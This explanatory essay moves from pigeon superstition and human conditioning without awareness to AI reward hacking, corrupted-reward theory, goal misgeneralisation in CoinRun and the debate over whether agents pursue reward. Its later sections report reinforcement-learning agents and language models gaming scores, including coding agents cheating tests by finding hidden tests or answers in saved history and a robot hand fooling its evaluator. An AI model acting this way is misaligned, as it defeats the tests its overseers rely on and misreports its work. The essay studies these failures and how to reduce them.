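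In the second experiment, Timberlake and Lucas trained two birds to peck the wall for food and two to turn in circles for it, then switched all four to the timer. Just after the switch, food was most likely to coincide with the trained act, so if coincidence could sustain a behaviour, the birds should have kept doing it. Instead, the trained act faded quickly, and the usual behaviour at the wall replaced it.

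In another experiment, the birds lost their food if they came within about 8 cm of the hopper, except in the first three seconds after a feeding. All four still began stepping and bobbing at the wall, and one kept doing it. The other three did it less as the days went by. The penalty led them to stand off to the side or circle instead, which were among the few routines other birds had already shown on the ordinary timer.

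The location of the food mattered more. When Timberlake and Lucas moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked around it with their heads down, much as pigeons do when foraging for scattered grain. The other two still spent time bobbing at a wall, though it held no food.

They found pecking only when they looked hard for it. One bird in four from a different breed pecked persistently, as did two of four birds watched for 50 sessions, though those two pecked in only about a fifth of the observations. Breed and length of training may therefore explain part of the difference between these results and the 1971 results.

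Timberlake and Lucas concluded that Skinner's explanation was wrong and that frequent feeding triggers parts of the pigeon's inherited food-seeking behaviour. They accepted that training and reward could adjust those parts. Their birds also had individual styles that Skinner would have recognised. Some scratched more and others swung their necks more, so an observer looking for differences could have found them.

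In *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner wrote that he was "quite sure of my original observation" and had repeated it many times, often in front of a lecture audience. He wrote that a hungry pigeon fed every twenty seconds will soon show a ritual of unpredictable form. Nobody disputes that the ritual appears, but a demonstration with one bird can't show whether its form is unpredictable. Testing that requires scoring several birds against a list of behaviours, and both of the later studies that did so found far more uniformity than Skinner had described.

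As Skinner said, a pigeon will go on for weeks doing something that has no effect on its food. But coincidence influences which behavior it repeats much less than he thought. That depends largely on the bird's inherited repertoire, the position of the hopper and earlier training. The two-action agent did not show this because it began with its choices exactly balanced, so the outcome depended entirely on chance. A language model rewarded at random is different because it starts with strong tendencies of its own.

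### Conditioning people without their noticing

Unlike pigeons, people can report whether they think an action brings a reward. For decades, psychologists argued over whether reward could change a person's behaviour without the person noticing.

Hineline (2013), in *The Evolving Behaviorist/Mentalist Disagreements*, traces much of the argument to an experiment by Greenspoon (1955). Greenspoon murmured "uh huh" whenever a participant said a plural noun. The number of plurals varied with the murmurs, yet most participants could not describe the connection. Critics answered that participants might have been following a *correlated hypothesis*, a wrong idea that happens to produce the right behaviour. Someone who decides that the experimenter likes hearing about fruit will say "apples, pears, plums" and receive approval for the plurals. An interviewer who asks about plurals will miss that this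 person is acting on a conscious belief.

Centers (1963) tried to avoid this by running his experiment in the waiting room, before participants thought it had started. A confederate agreed with whatever they said or repeated it back to them. The participants' opinions and offers of information responded clearly to this, but their questions did not.

Hefferline, Keenan and Harford (1959), in *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects*, had already found a more radical solution by rewarding a movement too small to notice. They taped electrodes to each participant's left hand and amplified the signal by a factor of a million. For each person they chose a twitch at the base of the thumb, measuring 1 to 3 microvolts, that occurred no more than once every minute or two. The participant lay back listening to music, and after ten minutes a loud hum began. Each twitch of the right size silenced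 the hum for 15 seconds or, if it was already silent, kept it off for another 15. This went on for an hour.

Twelve of the 24 adult participants produced unusable records because the equipment failed, the signal was too noisy or they would not sit still. The other 12 formed four groups of three, which differed in what the experimenters told them.

Three people thought the study was about the effect of noise on bodily tension and that they only had to listen. They twitched more and more often. In interviews afterwards, all three still believed they had not influenced the noise, and they seemed astounded to learn that they had.

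Three other subjects knew that an invisible response would stop the hum, but not which one. Two soon gave up searching. The third claimed to have found it: making faint rowing movements with both hands, wriggling the ankles slightly, shifting the jaw a little to the left, breathing out, and then waiting. This sequence looks a lot like a pigeon's ritual, except that part of it may have worked, since rowing uses the hands. If so, it was also a correlated hypothesis.

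Knowing which response was rewarded could hinder learning. Three people knew it was a tiny twitch of the left thumb, but two of them were so busy twitching on purpose that the small twitch had little chance to occur, and they showed no clear learning. The last three people also knew the response but could watch a meter for the first half-hour, and they earned much more silence than anyone else.

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a post on a behaviour analysts' blog, says this research demonstrated learning without awareness "beyond any reasonable doubt". That is too strong, because the central result comes from three people, and the experimenter judged the twitches by eye from a meter and pressed a key to stop the noise. No control group heard the same pattern of noise regardless of what they did, so the noise itself could have made people tense and twitchy. The post gives a good reply to this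 last objection: the twitches became less frequent once they no longer stopped the noise, even though the noise was then continuous. But the post is wrong to say that all four groups performed alike.

A follow-up, *Proprioceptive Discrimination of a Covert Operant without Its Observation by the Subject*, describes a participant who learned to press a key when he heard a tone, which sounded whenever his thumb twitched. After several sessions, the experimenters gradually faded the tone to nothing. He went on pressing at each twitch and reported that he still heard the tone. The twitch now controlled his behaviour, and his account of what he was responding to was false.

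In *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, a letter to everyone in his department, the psychologist William Brewer (1972) argued that there was no evidence for automatic, unconscious conditioning in adults, and that even the simplest results made sense only if people were aware of what was happening and formed expectations about it. The paper he enclosed appeared in 1974 as "There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans". For the thumb twitches to fit this thesis, each of the three uninformed people must have had some conscious idea that happened to produce twitches, perhaps of bracing their hands against the noise, and not mentioned it afterwards. This is possible, but nothing in their interviews supports it.

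More recent experiments hide the cue instead of the act. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione and colleagues (2008) masked the cues that signaled whether a response would win or lose money, so that participants could not consciously tell them apart. They reported that participants learned anyway. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found the effect only when participants attended to the place where the hidden cue appeared.

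Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, then ran a more sensitive version of the 2008 task, with masks before and after each cue. Participants did not learn which cues to approach and which to avoid, possibly because the hidden cue had vanished before the reward arrived. A second experiment therefore used continuous flash suppression, in which flickering patterns shown to one eye keep a person from seeing a picture shown to the other. The cue could now stay in place, unseen, while the participant acted and collected the reward. Skora and colleagues also replaced the money with a primary reward, which, like food, is rewarding without any learning. Participants still did not learn, and the researchers reported positive evidence that the effect was absent, not just a failure to find it.

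Related studies also suggest that people must be aware of cues to learn from them by reward. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, people's hearts slowed after a wrong choice when they could see the cues, but not when the cues were hidden. Skora, Scott and Jocham, in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, found that people must also be aware of cues they have already learned in order to act on them. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, found the same for habits.

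These results are compatible with Hefferline's, because participants in the experiments were unaware of different things. The people in Skora's studies could not see the cue they needed to choose correctly. Hefferline's participants heard the hum but did not notice their own movement, while Greenspoon's missed only the connection between plurals and approval. There is now good evidence against learning from cues that people can't see. The evidence that people can learn without noticing what they do, or why it is rewarded, is older and more limited, but the newer work doesn't contradict it.

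### Whether the pigeon has a reason

Most people who saw a pigeon turning in circles before a meal would say it was turning to get food, which credits the bird with a reason. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that reinforcement can give an animal such reasons without the animal having to reflect.

He started with a puzzle about meaning. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing doesn't help break it, because the glass would also break if she sang nonsense. If brain states are like that note, they move muscles through their physical properties, and what they mean makes no difference.

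Suppose, though, that a pigeon gets grain for pecking a key when a light is red and nothing when it is green. Some state of its brain, C, occurs when the light is red, and in that sense *indicates* red. Pecks that follow C bring grain, so reinforcement strengthens the connection from C to pecking. If C had occurred at random, or under the green light, the connection would not have strengthened. C therefore causes pecking because of what it indicates. Dretske called the light coming on the *triggering cause* of a particular peck. He called the fact that C indicates red the *structuring cause*, which explains why C leads to pecking.

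C now has the function of indicating red, so it is in error if an orange light triggers it. Dretske regarded such a state as a simple belief. The matching desire is the condition that makes grain work as a reward, in this case hunger, and the bird needs no thoughts about the belief or the desire.

He excluded two kinds of connection. The first is the kind found in a thermostat, which contains a strip of metal that bends with the temperature. An engineer connected the strip to the furnace, so the reason for the connection is the engineer's. The second kind is instinct. Natural selection set up those connections in the animal's ancestors, and what the animal's own states indicate played no part.

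Skinner's hopping pigeon, fed on a timer, waited 10 to 20 seconds after a meal before it began to hop, so something in it was tracking time, and a long wait did mean that food was near. If Skinner's explanation is right, feedings connected that internal state to hopping. What the state indicated then helps to explain when the bird hopped, but it can't explain why the bird hopped rather than bowed. There was never a condition in which hopping brought food, so nothing in the bird could have indicated one.

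On Dretske's account, it is doubtful that the bird even falsely believed that hopping produced grain, since a state acquires the function of indicating something during a period when it actually does so. A second bird might earn its grain by hopping for a month, until the experimenter quietly connected the feeder to a clock. That bird would have a reason to keep hopping, though an outdated one, but its behavior would look the same as the first bird's.

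This result is uncomfortable because reasons seem to depend on what is in an animal's head now. If the two birds' brains were identical, it would be strange for only one of them to have a reason. People also act on beliefs that were never true, like the card player who thinks his seat is lucky. A defender of Dretske can answer that the card player formed his false belief from concepts he learned elsewhere, which a pigeon probably can't do. But the account of the pigeon then depends on how rich its mind is, which the experiments don't measure.

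If the later experimenters are right, the bird has learned from its own experience that food is due, and that could be a true belief in Dretske's sense. The bobbing or pecking comes from its inherited repertoire and owes little to what followed when the bird did it before. In that case the bird expects food but doesn't bob in order to get it, just as a person waiting for a meal doesn't salivate in order to get it.

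In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He thought that those that use a model of their environment to search through the consequences of possible actions could reasonably be said to act for reasons. A planner like the one in Colonel Hamilton's story would qualify, but an agent trained with plain REINFORCE, which has no model of what produces its reward, would have only minimal agency.

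A pigeon that searched forward in this way should change its behaviour when the consequences change. When approaching the hopper lost them food, all four of Timberlake and Lucas's birds approached it at first, and one never stopped. Williams and Williams's pigeons pecked even though pecking lost them food. Both results count against forward search, at least in these settings. However, a bird could be searching with a poor model, and the other three birds at the hopper did gradually change their behaviour.

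Hefferline's three uninformed participants are a harder case because the two philosophers' standards lead to different conclusions about them. Unlike the pigeon's turns, their twitches did bring the reward, and became more frequent as a result. The participants seem to have twitched to get quiet by Dretske's standard, but not by Butlin's, because they could not have compared the results of twitching and keeping still without knowing that they were twitching.

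## A racing boat that never finishes the race

The boat in the video game CoastRunners outscored human players without racing. Its actions earned every point, whereas the hopping of Skinner's pigeon did nothing to bring its food.

Most people understand the goal of CoastRunners as finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, explains that the researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained an agent on its score.

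The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, reaching them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score averaged 20% higher than that of human players, and was higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a Lego-stacking task in which the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

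### How trial and error finds the lagoon

OpenAI's post doesn't describe the training step by step, but the update rule suggests how it could have gone. An untrained boat steers more or less at random, so it has almost no chance of finishing the course, but it sometimes hits a target. The update then strengthens the steering that came just before the hit. In the lagoon, that steering leaves the boat close to two more targets, and if it keeps turning after the third, it returns to where the first one was. Arriving before that target reappears earns nothing, and arriving late wastes time, so the circles that match the targets' timing earn the most points and become more likely. Each small improvement earns more points by itself, so the boat never has to plan a circle.

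An example with invented numbers shows what happens once the boat can both race and circle the lagoon. Suppose the course takes two minutes and has 30 targets worth a point each, while a lap of the lagoon takes ten seconds and has three such targets. In two minutes, racing earns 30 points and circling earns 36, or 20% more. The boat starts with a 50% chance of choosing each and learns by the averaged softmax update used for the drone, with a learning rate of 0.1. The first update raises its chance of circling to 57%, and after ten updates it is about 89%.

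The finish line isn't part of this calculation, and a fire or a collision affects training only if the boat loses points or takes longer to reach the next target. On a benchmark that listed only scores, this boat would have looked like a better racer than a human, so somebody had to watch it to find out that it wasn't racing.

A bonus of 10 points for finishing would make racing worth 40 points in this example, and the update would then make racing more likely. But the boat would get the bonus only by finishing the course, and a boat that settled into the lagoon early might almost never finish. Designers therefore like to reward steps along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a case of reward shaping, and note that shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the rewards are *potential-based*, meaning that they depend only on the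 change in some measure of position. If the boat gained a point for every ten metres forward along the course and lost one for every ten metres back, a full circle would earn nothing.

### Two worlds with the same rewards

Potential-based rewards help designers who already know what they want, but the boat had only the score to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues asked whether an agent with only its reward to learn from could ever discover that the reward was wrong.

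They give each situation s two rewards between 0 and 1. The *true reward*, Ṙ(s), is what the designers would want the agent to receive there. The *observed reward*, R̂(s), is what it actually receives. A corruption function C, which can differ from one situation to the next, turns the first into the second:

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

On most of the boat's possible routes, the observed reward equals the true reward. In the lagoon, the observed reward is high but the true reward is 0. "Corruption" here means any mismatch between the two, whether it comes from a broken sensor, a bug or a badly chosen score.

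Suppose the boat can spend each of 100 steps either in the lagoon or on the course, and travel between them takes no time. It observes a reward of 1 in the lagoon and 0.8 on the course. At least two worlds fit those observations:

| Place | Observed reward | True reward if the designers want a race | True reward if they want targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagoon | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Course | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

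In the first world, the scoring is wrong in the lagoon, while in the second it is wrong on the course and circling is a clever discovery. The boat observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way however well it learns.

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than one that knows which world it is in. If the boat always circles, it earns a true total of 0 in the first world and 100 in the second. If it always races, it earns 80 and 20. The two totals add up to 100 for any mixture of circling and racing, because each place's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. The best possible totals, 80 and 100, add up to 180, so the boat's two regrets must add up to 80 and at least one must be 40 or more. Dividing its time equally gives a regret of 40 in each world, which is the best it can guarantee, while the worst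 possible regret is 80.

The general result, a *no-free-lunch theorem*, uses the same pairing. Every world has a mirror world in which each true reward Ṙ(s) becomes 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption changes so that every observed reward stays the same. The theorem applies when rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and the agent can't rule out any true reward function or form of corruption. Every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

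The second assumption is extreme, since designers usually get most of the score right. If any corruption is possible, observed reward has no connection with true reward, and Everitt and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising.

The second theorem is more troubling because it holds even when the agent has a lot of help. The agent knows that at most two situations have corrupted rewards and that high true rewards are common, and it can go anywhere and stay there. An agent that maximises observed reward can still end up with nearly the worst possible regret. So can a more careful agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. The careful agent knows that some rewards may be wrong but not which ones, so it settles where the evidence looks best, even though that place is nearly worthless in one of the worlds that fit its observations.

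### Information from outside the lagoon

The boat learns the lagoon's reward only by being in the lagoon, so if the reward there is inflated, it has no other source to check it against. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets an agent in one situation learn the reward of another. In the two-world example, one reliable rating of the lagoon is enough to determine which world the boat is in. If a person watches a recording of the circling and rates it 0, the boat is in the first world.

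An agent that can't be sure any single source of feedback is reliable can compare several. If feedback is faulty in at most q situations, the agent can work out the true reward of any place that it can observe from more than 2q situations, because the correct readings will outnumber the faulty ones. One situation known to be free of faults is also enough, such as the laboratory where the agent goes for inspection. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes each place only from that place, so it can't meet either condition unless its reward has no faults to begin with.

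OpenAI suggested remedies that also use outside information. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or people could rate its runs. It could also train on many similar games and infer what racing games usually reward, though OpenAI warned that this might go wrong too. A typical racing game penalizes driving off the road only slightly, and an agent could apply that lesson in a setting where leaving the road matters much more.

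The majority vote works only if the faults depend on where the agent is when it receives the feedback. If people misjudge the lagoon itself, they will misjudge it wherever the agent is, and asking more people won't help. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator.

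### Picking at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues also consider what an agent can do without extra information. A *quantilising* agent explores every situation, lists those where the observed reward is above a threshold, and picks one of them at random. If the list has nine good places and one with an inflated reward, it picks a good one nine times out of ten. If the inflated reward is the highest, an agent that always takes the highest observed reward will pick it every time.

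They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. Several goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Over 100 runs, Q-learning, the table-based rule that ignored interruptions, averaged an observed reward of 0.924 but a true reward of only 0.009. The quantilising agents had almost the same observed reward, but their true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. Their results varied widely between runs, as one would expect when a single random pick decides where the agent stays.

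The method makes the agent less likely to seek out wrong rewards, but it doesn't help the agent identify them, and it needs good options to greatly outnumber bad ones. If at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt, and the agent has the same help as in the second theorem, its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The boat would be harder to protect because it chooses between ways of steering. Thousands of slightly different circles may score well, and a random pick among them would still leave it in the lagoon. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a version that chooses among policies that draw their reward from different places, but it requires estimating the value of every fixed policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

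### What the boat would have had to know

One objection is that OpenAI wrote a bad reward and the boat did what it was trained to do. Krakovna and colleagues agree that such behaviour comes from a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". They add that finding a loophole is a good sign for researchers who only want to know how well an algorithm can maximise a score. They also expect precise rewards to matter more as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

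The objection is right about who made the mistake, but a person might have noticed it and the boat could not have. To see that circling was wrong, the boat would have needed to know that boats in a race are supposed to reach the finish, that its designers wanted it to race, and that they were using points as a stand-in for racing well. It could then have concluded that points from the lagoon didn't count for much. A human player gets most of this from the word "race" and from having seen other races, while the boat's training gave it only the game and the score.

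Knowing the designers' purpose would not have been enough, because the boat would also have had to put that purpose ahead of the points. Some agents, discussed in a later section, know the purpose and exploit the score anyway. Correcting the score doesn't guarantee success either, since an agent can learn the wrong target even from a correct reward.

### Current models and flawed tests

Unlike the boat, language models have been trained on a great deal of text about what races and software tests are for, but they still exploit flawed scoring, at rates that vary widely. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. The agents were told to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed the tests must have cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks based on repairs to real software projects, but only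 2.9% of a comparable set based on short programming puzzles.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models cheated. On another set of puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but only 1% of the time under a strict one with instructions to stop and explain any flawed test and not to shape its code around the tests. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict prompt. A written instruction can thus give a model information about the designers' purpose that a score leaves out. The strict prompt also gave the models an alternative to cheating, which may account for part of the drop.

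Reinforcement seems to make the problem worse. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement training for reasoning, using eight settings that included sales and customer service. In every pair, the trained model exploited the scoring more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The researchers could not tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had taught a style of reasoning that leads to them.

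*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of passed coding tasks in which at least one attempt showed deliberate cheating. On SWE-Bench Pro, which also uses repairs to real software, the share rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for its Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the drop came from models no longer looking up the answer in the project's saved history. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment, because the models did not all have the same access to that history or to the internet. On Terminal-Bench, a different set of tasks, the share rose from 1.5% for Fable 5 to 3.0% for Fable 5.1.

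Cheating on this scale can make a test result meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in 50% of attempts, based on the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

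Better tests can reduce reward hacking. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research judgement, reports none in the official submissions of four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and attributes this partly to carefully designed prompts and tasks. But fixing one exploit can leave others open. Luo and colleagues stopped agents from getting one task's answer from the project's history and confirmed that the old exploit no longer worked. When they ran fresh agents on the repaired task, an agent in one of seven attempts found a copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the files.

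## A game agent that runs right instead of to the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game agent that learned to run right instead of to the coin, even though its reward measured exactly what the researchers wanted. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, had trained the boat on a score that did not measure racing.

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills it. Only the coin brings a reward, which Langosco and colleagues set at 10. They trained their agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps,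 and it learned to reach the coin reliably.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. They consider it more dangerous than a loss of skills, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

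Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that only moved right, with random jumps and drops, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage probably comes from avoiding obstacles. In one level, the agent jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

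Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an agent that can't see the coin. Their own agent missed the coin less often than the baseline agent did, so it may have had a slight tendency to move toward the coin.

### Why the reward could not choose

In training, every run that reached the end of the level also reached the coin. If the researchers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end instead, every run would have earned the same reward, so every update would have been the same. Given the same random choices, training would have produced the same network. Training the agent to get the coin therefore differed from training it to run right only in what the researchers intended.

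The boat scored highly for behaviour its designers didn't want. The CoinRun agent scores low when it runs past a coin, so its reward is correct even then. But during training the agent never had to choose between the coin and the end of the level, so it never got the low score that could have corrected it.

Since the reward didn't favour either target, the outcome depended on what the network learned most easily. Running right takes much the same action everywhere, while going to the coin requires finding it on the screen. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to replace the intended goal with one that relies on simpler features or comes up more often than the reward does.

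They also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training was compatible with seeking either yellow things or lines, so whether this result counts as a success or a failure depends on which the designers wanted.

Parts of a single agent can learn different targets. The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no clear difference. To distinguish reaching the wall from moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, which showed that the critic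 had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to go right.

An agent like this may have no goal, only a habit of pressing one button. Langosco and colleagues propose a test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. They tried it on artificial paths in a small grid. The test gave the goal explanation a probability of 99.99% for paths that led to the goal's old location from any starting point, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so calling "run right" the CoinRun agent's goal remains a matter of judgement.

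### Moving some of the coins

Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent went for the coin far more often if just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place.

Running right earned almost as much reward as going for the coin. Suppose an agent that always runs right gets the coin in every ordinary level and in 55% of the levels where it has been moved. If the coin is moved in 2% of levels, this agent averages 9.91 points per level, while an agent that goes for the coin averages 10. That difference of less than 1% was enough to change what the agent learned, presumably because no other part of the reward favoured running past the coin.

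In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent then found coins anywhere in a level, a result similar to that of scattering coins over whole levels during training.

Other tasks need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed in larger and larger areas around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

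If levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one are rare enough, a policy with the wrong goal earns almost the maximum average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible reward, is largest. An agent that runs right has zero regret on an ordinary CoinRun level and a regret of 10 on a level where it misses the coin. The method would therefore concentrate on levels with moved coins, even if they were only one in ten thousand. It showed promise in experiments, but it can only find situations that the simulator can produce.

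Armstrong and colleagues instead let a person choose the reward. Their method compares images from training with unlabelled images from the new levels and produces two candidate rewards, which here corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. The person looks at an example of each and picks one. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got 71.70% of the moved coins. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, with no human choice, got 65.42%. Most of the researchers' work is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary to the company where some of them worked.

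### What earlier training leaves behind

CoinRun showed that an agent can learn the wrong target, but not which one it will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict the target from an agent's training history. They trained 108 small agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some learned to find one object and others learned two in succession. Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. Many pairs included colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

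The agents' choices were largely predictable, even though nothing in their training determined how they should choose. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs, those scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found with the yellow gem. This suggests that designers can't assume one type of agent will resolve an ambiguity the way another did.

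Earlier goals also persisted through later training. An agent trained on one object and then on another still favoured features of the first, even when the second object had none of them.

If the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second object's new feature. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings would value rings less than if its first object had not been red. A plausible reason is that going for red already works in the second stage, so the reward has little left to correct. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*, and Brown and Young based their predictive model partly on theories of animal learning. Training order also mattered, since swapping two goals that shared a feature could produce an agent with quite different preferences.

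Language models also go through several stages of training, often with more than one kind of reinforcement, so earlier stages could affect them in the same way. Brown and Young did not test this, and their agents were far smaller than language models.

The evidence from language models is less direct. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post, mentions a speculation that reinforcement with well-designed rewards taught models to be persistent, and that this persistence later led them to game tasks they could not solve honestly. If so, the cause would be the same as in CoinRun. When every training task has an honest solution, an agent whose goal is to solve tasks honestly and one whose goal is to pass by any means could earn the same reward. An impossible task would reveal the difference, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

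Zhong and colleagues separated them in this way with coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, and some models cheated on most of the tasks. But that doesn't show where the cheating came from. Langosco and colleagues knew that their reward was correct in every training level because they had built the levels. A developer who trains a language model on a huge number of coding tasks can rarely be sure that none of them rewarded a cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran into this problem when they found that reinforcement made models exploit flawed scoring more often. The cause matters because correcting the scores would help if training had rewarded cheating, but would do little if the models had learned the wrong lesson from correct scores.

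### Whether an agent wants its reward

We could say the CoinRun agent wants the coin or the right-hand end, but not that it wants the number 10 it gets as reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner similarly argues that reinforcement won't usually turn much more capable agents into *reward optimisers*, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. A person who learned to like pizza because it tastes good would be a reward optimiser if they preferred the brain's reward signal without the pizza to the pizza without the signal.

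His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Before each press, the robot has been working out where the trash is and how to pick it up, so the reward strengthens that kind of processing. The robot may later discover that the button changes its behaviour. It could then press the button itself, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to. It has learned to make decisions about trash, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead.

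Turner first said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He corrected the claim in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. In the revised version, he says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't use a model of the world to plan. They include REINFORCE and PPO, the method that trained the CoinRun agent. Turner accepts that some other algorithms produce agents that pursue reward. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent that ran value iteration to completion would travel there to take it. Turner thinks this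 matters little for real agents, which can't explore everything.

People disagree about whether the limited claim still covers the agents they worry about. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern, who argued that many reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. It asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which algorithms do.

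### The case that training selects reward-seekers

Paul Christiano, the lead author of a widely used method for learning rewards from human choices, made the strongest objection in the comments on the essay. Training favours whatever policy earns the most reward. A system that understands the world well will tend to earn more by doing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, because the reward almost never matches the task exactly. He therefore expects training to select the reward-seeking policy over time. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI whose work is rated by people. It can nearly always do slightly better by working out what will get the highest rating.

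Turner had anticipated part of this in the essay, arguing that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their aim. His example of a goal that is also the only red object fits the original CoinRun levels, where selecting for getting the coin selected equally for reaching the end. But Christiano's objection concerns cases where the reward and the task call for different behavior, so training no longer selects for both equally.

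For those cases, Turner relies on limits to what the agent tries. In a reply to Christiano, he imagined an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and is then offered a blueberry worth 100. If the agent understands its own training, it can predict that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future and so get fewer raspberries. It therefore avoids the blueberry, and the large reward never changes it. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, objected that an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict the reward of 100, and would go for the blueberry. Cannell is right if the agent chooses by predicted reward, but he and Turner disagree about whether it does.

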